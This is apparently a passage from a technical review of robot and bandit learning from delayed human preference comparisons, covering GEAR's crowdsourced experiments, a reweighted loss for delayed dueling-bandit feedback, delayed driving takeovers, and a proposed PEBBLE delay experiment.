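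GEAR learned all four simulated tasks with a scripted teacher and did better than both HuGE and an agent trained on a reward learned from comparisons. Neither of those methods had been adapted to handle unreachable states, and the robot got trapped more often with HuGE than with GEAR. As with HuGE, asking the teacher less often saved labels but delayed the first successes. The experiments did not add errors to the labels, so they show that GEAR suits robots without resets, but not that it handles noise better than a learned reward.

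Balsells and colleagues then used paid strangers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to teach two real robots:

| | Wheeled robot crossing a living room | Robot arm pushing a bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 453 | 200 |
| People | 40 | 22 |
| Duration | 8 hours | 1 hour |
| Average time between labels | 64 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Demonstrations at the start | about 10 | 10 |

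Both robots improved during training and learned their tasks. These are the best real-world results for asynchronous comparisons because the labellers were neither experts nor colleagues of the researchers. Labellers averaged about 11 labels each on the wheeled robot and nine on the arm, so no single labeller had to stay available.

The experiments do not show how much the labels contributed, because the demonstrations already showed a way to do each task and there was no comparison with a robot trained from the demonstrations alone or from a reward model. Someone also had to nudge the object out of a corner about every half hour, so the arm was not quite autonomous. Balsells and colleagues report the timing of labels only as totals, so the delay of an individual label is unknown.

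GEAR is designed to tolerate labelling errors, but its developers still removed careless labellers in a related simulation. They excluded 12 of the 78 people who labelled for it on the same website, mostly using four test questions with known answers in every set of 12. The remaining 66 people gave 445 labels, and the robot learned about as well from these as from expert labels.

### Correcting for comparisons that don't arrive

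Most theory of delayed feedback concerns numerical rewards. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends it to comparisons. In a dueling bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses two options, such as two prompts for a language model, and learns which won. The choice doesn't affect which options come next, so the problem is much simpler than controlling a robot.

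Each answer arrives after a random number of rounds. The program accepts it only within a cut-off of $M$ rounds, which happens with a probability $\rho$ that the program must know in advance. Write $y = 1$ if the first option won and $y = 0$ if the second did. The loss for one comparison is

$$-\big[\,\omega y \log \hat P + (1-\omega y)\log(1-\hat P)\,\big],$$

where $\hat P$ is the predicted probability that the first option wins. The weight $\omega$ is $1/\rho$ if the answer has arrived in time and 0 if it hasn't.

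Suppose the program compares the same two options 100 times, the first wins 60 times, and 75% of the answers arrive, so the program receives 45 wins for the first option. A comparison without an answer has $\omega y = 0$, which this loss counts as a win for the second option. Without a correction, the first option would seem to win 45% of the time, less often than the second. Dividing each win by 0.75 restores the 60%.

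But the correction solves a problem that the loss creates. If the program leaves out the 25 missing comparisons, it has 45 wins in 75 answers, which is also 60%. PEBBLE and the 2017 method train only on the answers they have, so they don't need this correction when answers go missing at random.

The correction also doesn't help when one answer is more likely to go missing than the other. Suppose 60 people prefer A and 90% of them answer in time, while 40 prefer B and only 60% of them do. The program receives 54 votes for A and 24 for B. A's share comes out at 69% whether the program ignores the missing votes or divides 54 by the overall arrival rate of 0.78. Recovering the true 60% would require a separate arrival rate for each answer.

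In tests on simulated data and 29 tasks of choosing the best prompt from 500, Wang and colleagues found lower losses than with two simpler approaches, one that left out unanswered comparisons and one that filled them in with the model's own predictions. The advantage over leaving comparisons out is surprising, given the arithmetic above. The algorithm picks the first option as its current best and the second partly to explore. Every pending answer counts as a win for the second, so the correction may make the algorithm explore more, which could explain the advantage.

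They also prove a bound on regret, which here means the total value lost by not always choosing the best option. Over $T$ rounds with $d$ features per option, and leaving out a constant for the shape of the preference curve, it grows no faster than roughly

$$\frac{M}{\rho}\,d\sqrt{T}.$$

A longer cut-off lets in more answers but can weaken the guarantee. If each pending answer has a 10% chance of arriving in any round, a cut-off of 10 rounds lets in 65% of them and gives an $M/\rho$ of 15, while a cut-off of 20 lets in 88% but raises $M/\rho$ to 23. The guarantee only limits the worst case, so it doesn't follow that throwing away late answers improves results in practice.

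The larger obstacle for robots is that a delayed label changes the data the agent collects next, an effect that bandit problems leave out. Wang and colleagues list preference-based reinforcement learning with delays as future work.

### When lateness changes what a comparison means

An ordinary comparison stays true however late it arrives, but one that a program infers from what a person does and when may not. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, study supervisors who take control when a robot makes mistakes. A stretch of driving that ended in a takeover seems worse than one that didn't, but the supervisor may have been alert during the first and distracted during the second.

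The supervisor therefore rates afterwards how late each takeover was, from 1 (after a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent a crash). The program compares two stretches only if the takeover rating in one is at least as high as the level of error the supervisor was tolerating in the other. A stretch with a takeover at level 3 was worse than one in which the supervisor tolerated errors up to level 2 and didn't take over. If the supervisor took over at level 1 in one stretch and would have tolerated level 3 in the other, either could be worse, so the program draws no conclusion. It then uses the Bradley–Terry model to fit a cost function to the comparisons.

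In simulated highway driving, cars trained with the supervisors' ratings travelled 928 units on average before the run ended. The average fell to 706 when the program replaced those ratings with the levels it had asked the supervisors to aim for. Labelling projects could likewise record when each clip was made and when its label arrived. These times don't affect whether an ordinary comparison is correct, but they would show how old the labels are and let researchers measure the harm from the delay.

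### The missing test

No published experiment seems to vary only the delay of PEBBLE's labels. The closest results change something else as well. In Christiano et al. (2017), collecting all labels at the start of training harmed performance a lot, but it also left later behaviour unlabelled. Hu and colleagues showed that recent clips help PEBBLE more than old ones, but the teacher in their experiments answered immediately.

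The experiment would be easy to run with a scripted teacher, because the program would only have to withhold each correct answer for a set number of steps, say 0, 20,000 or 200,000, while the agent kept training. All runs should start from the same first batch of labels and use the same number of labels in total. Matching the totals takes some care, because with a delay of 200,000 steps the answers to the last queries would arrive after training had ended. Running each delay with and without relabelling would show how much relabelling reduces the harm caused by late answers. A further run could release the same answers in bursts with the same average delay, to separate the effect of old clips from the effect of long gaps between corrections.
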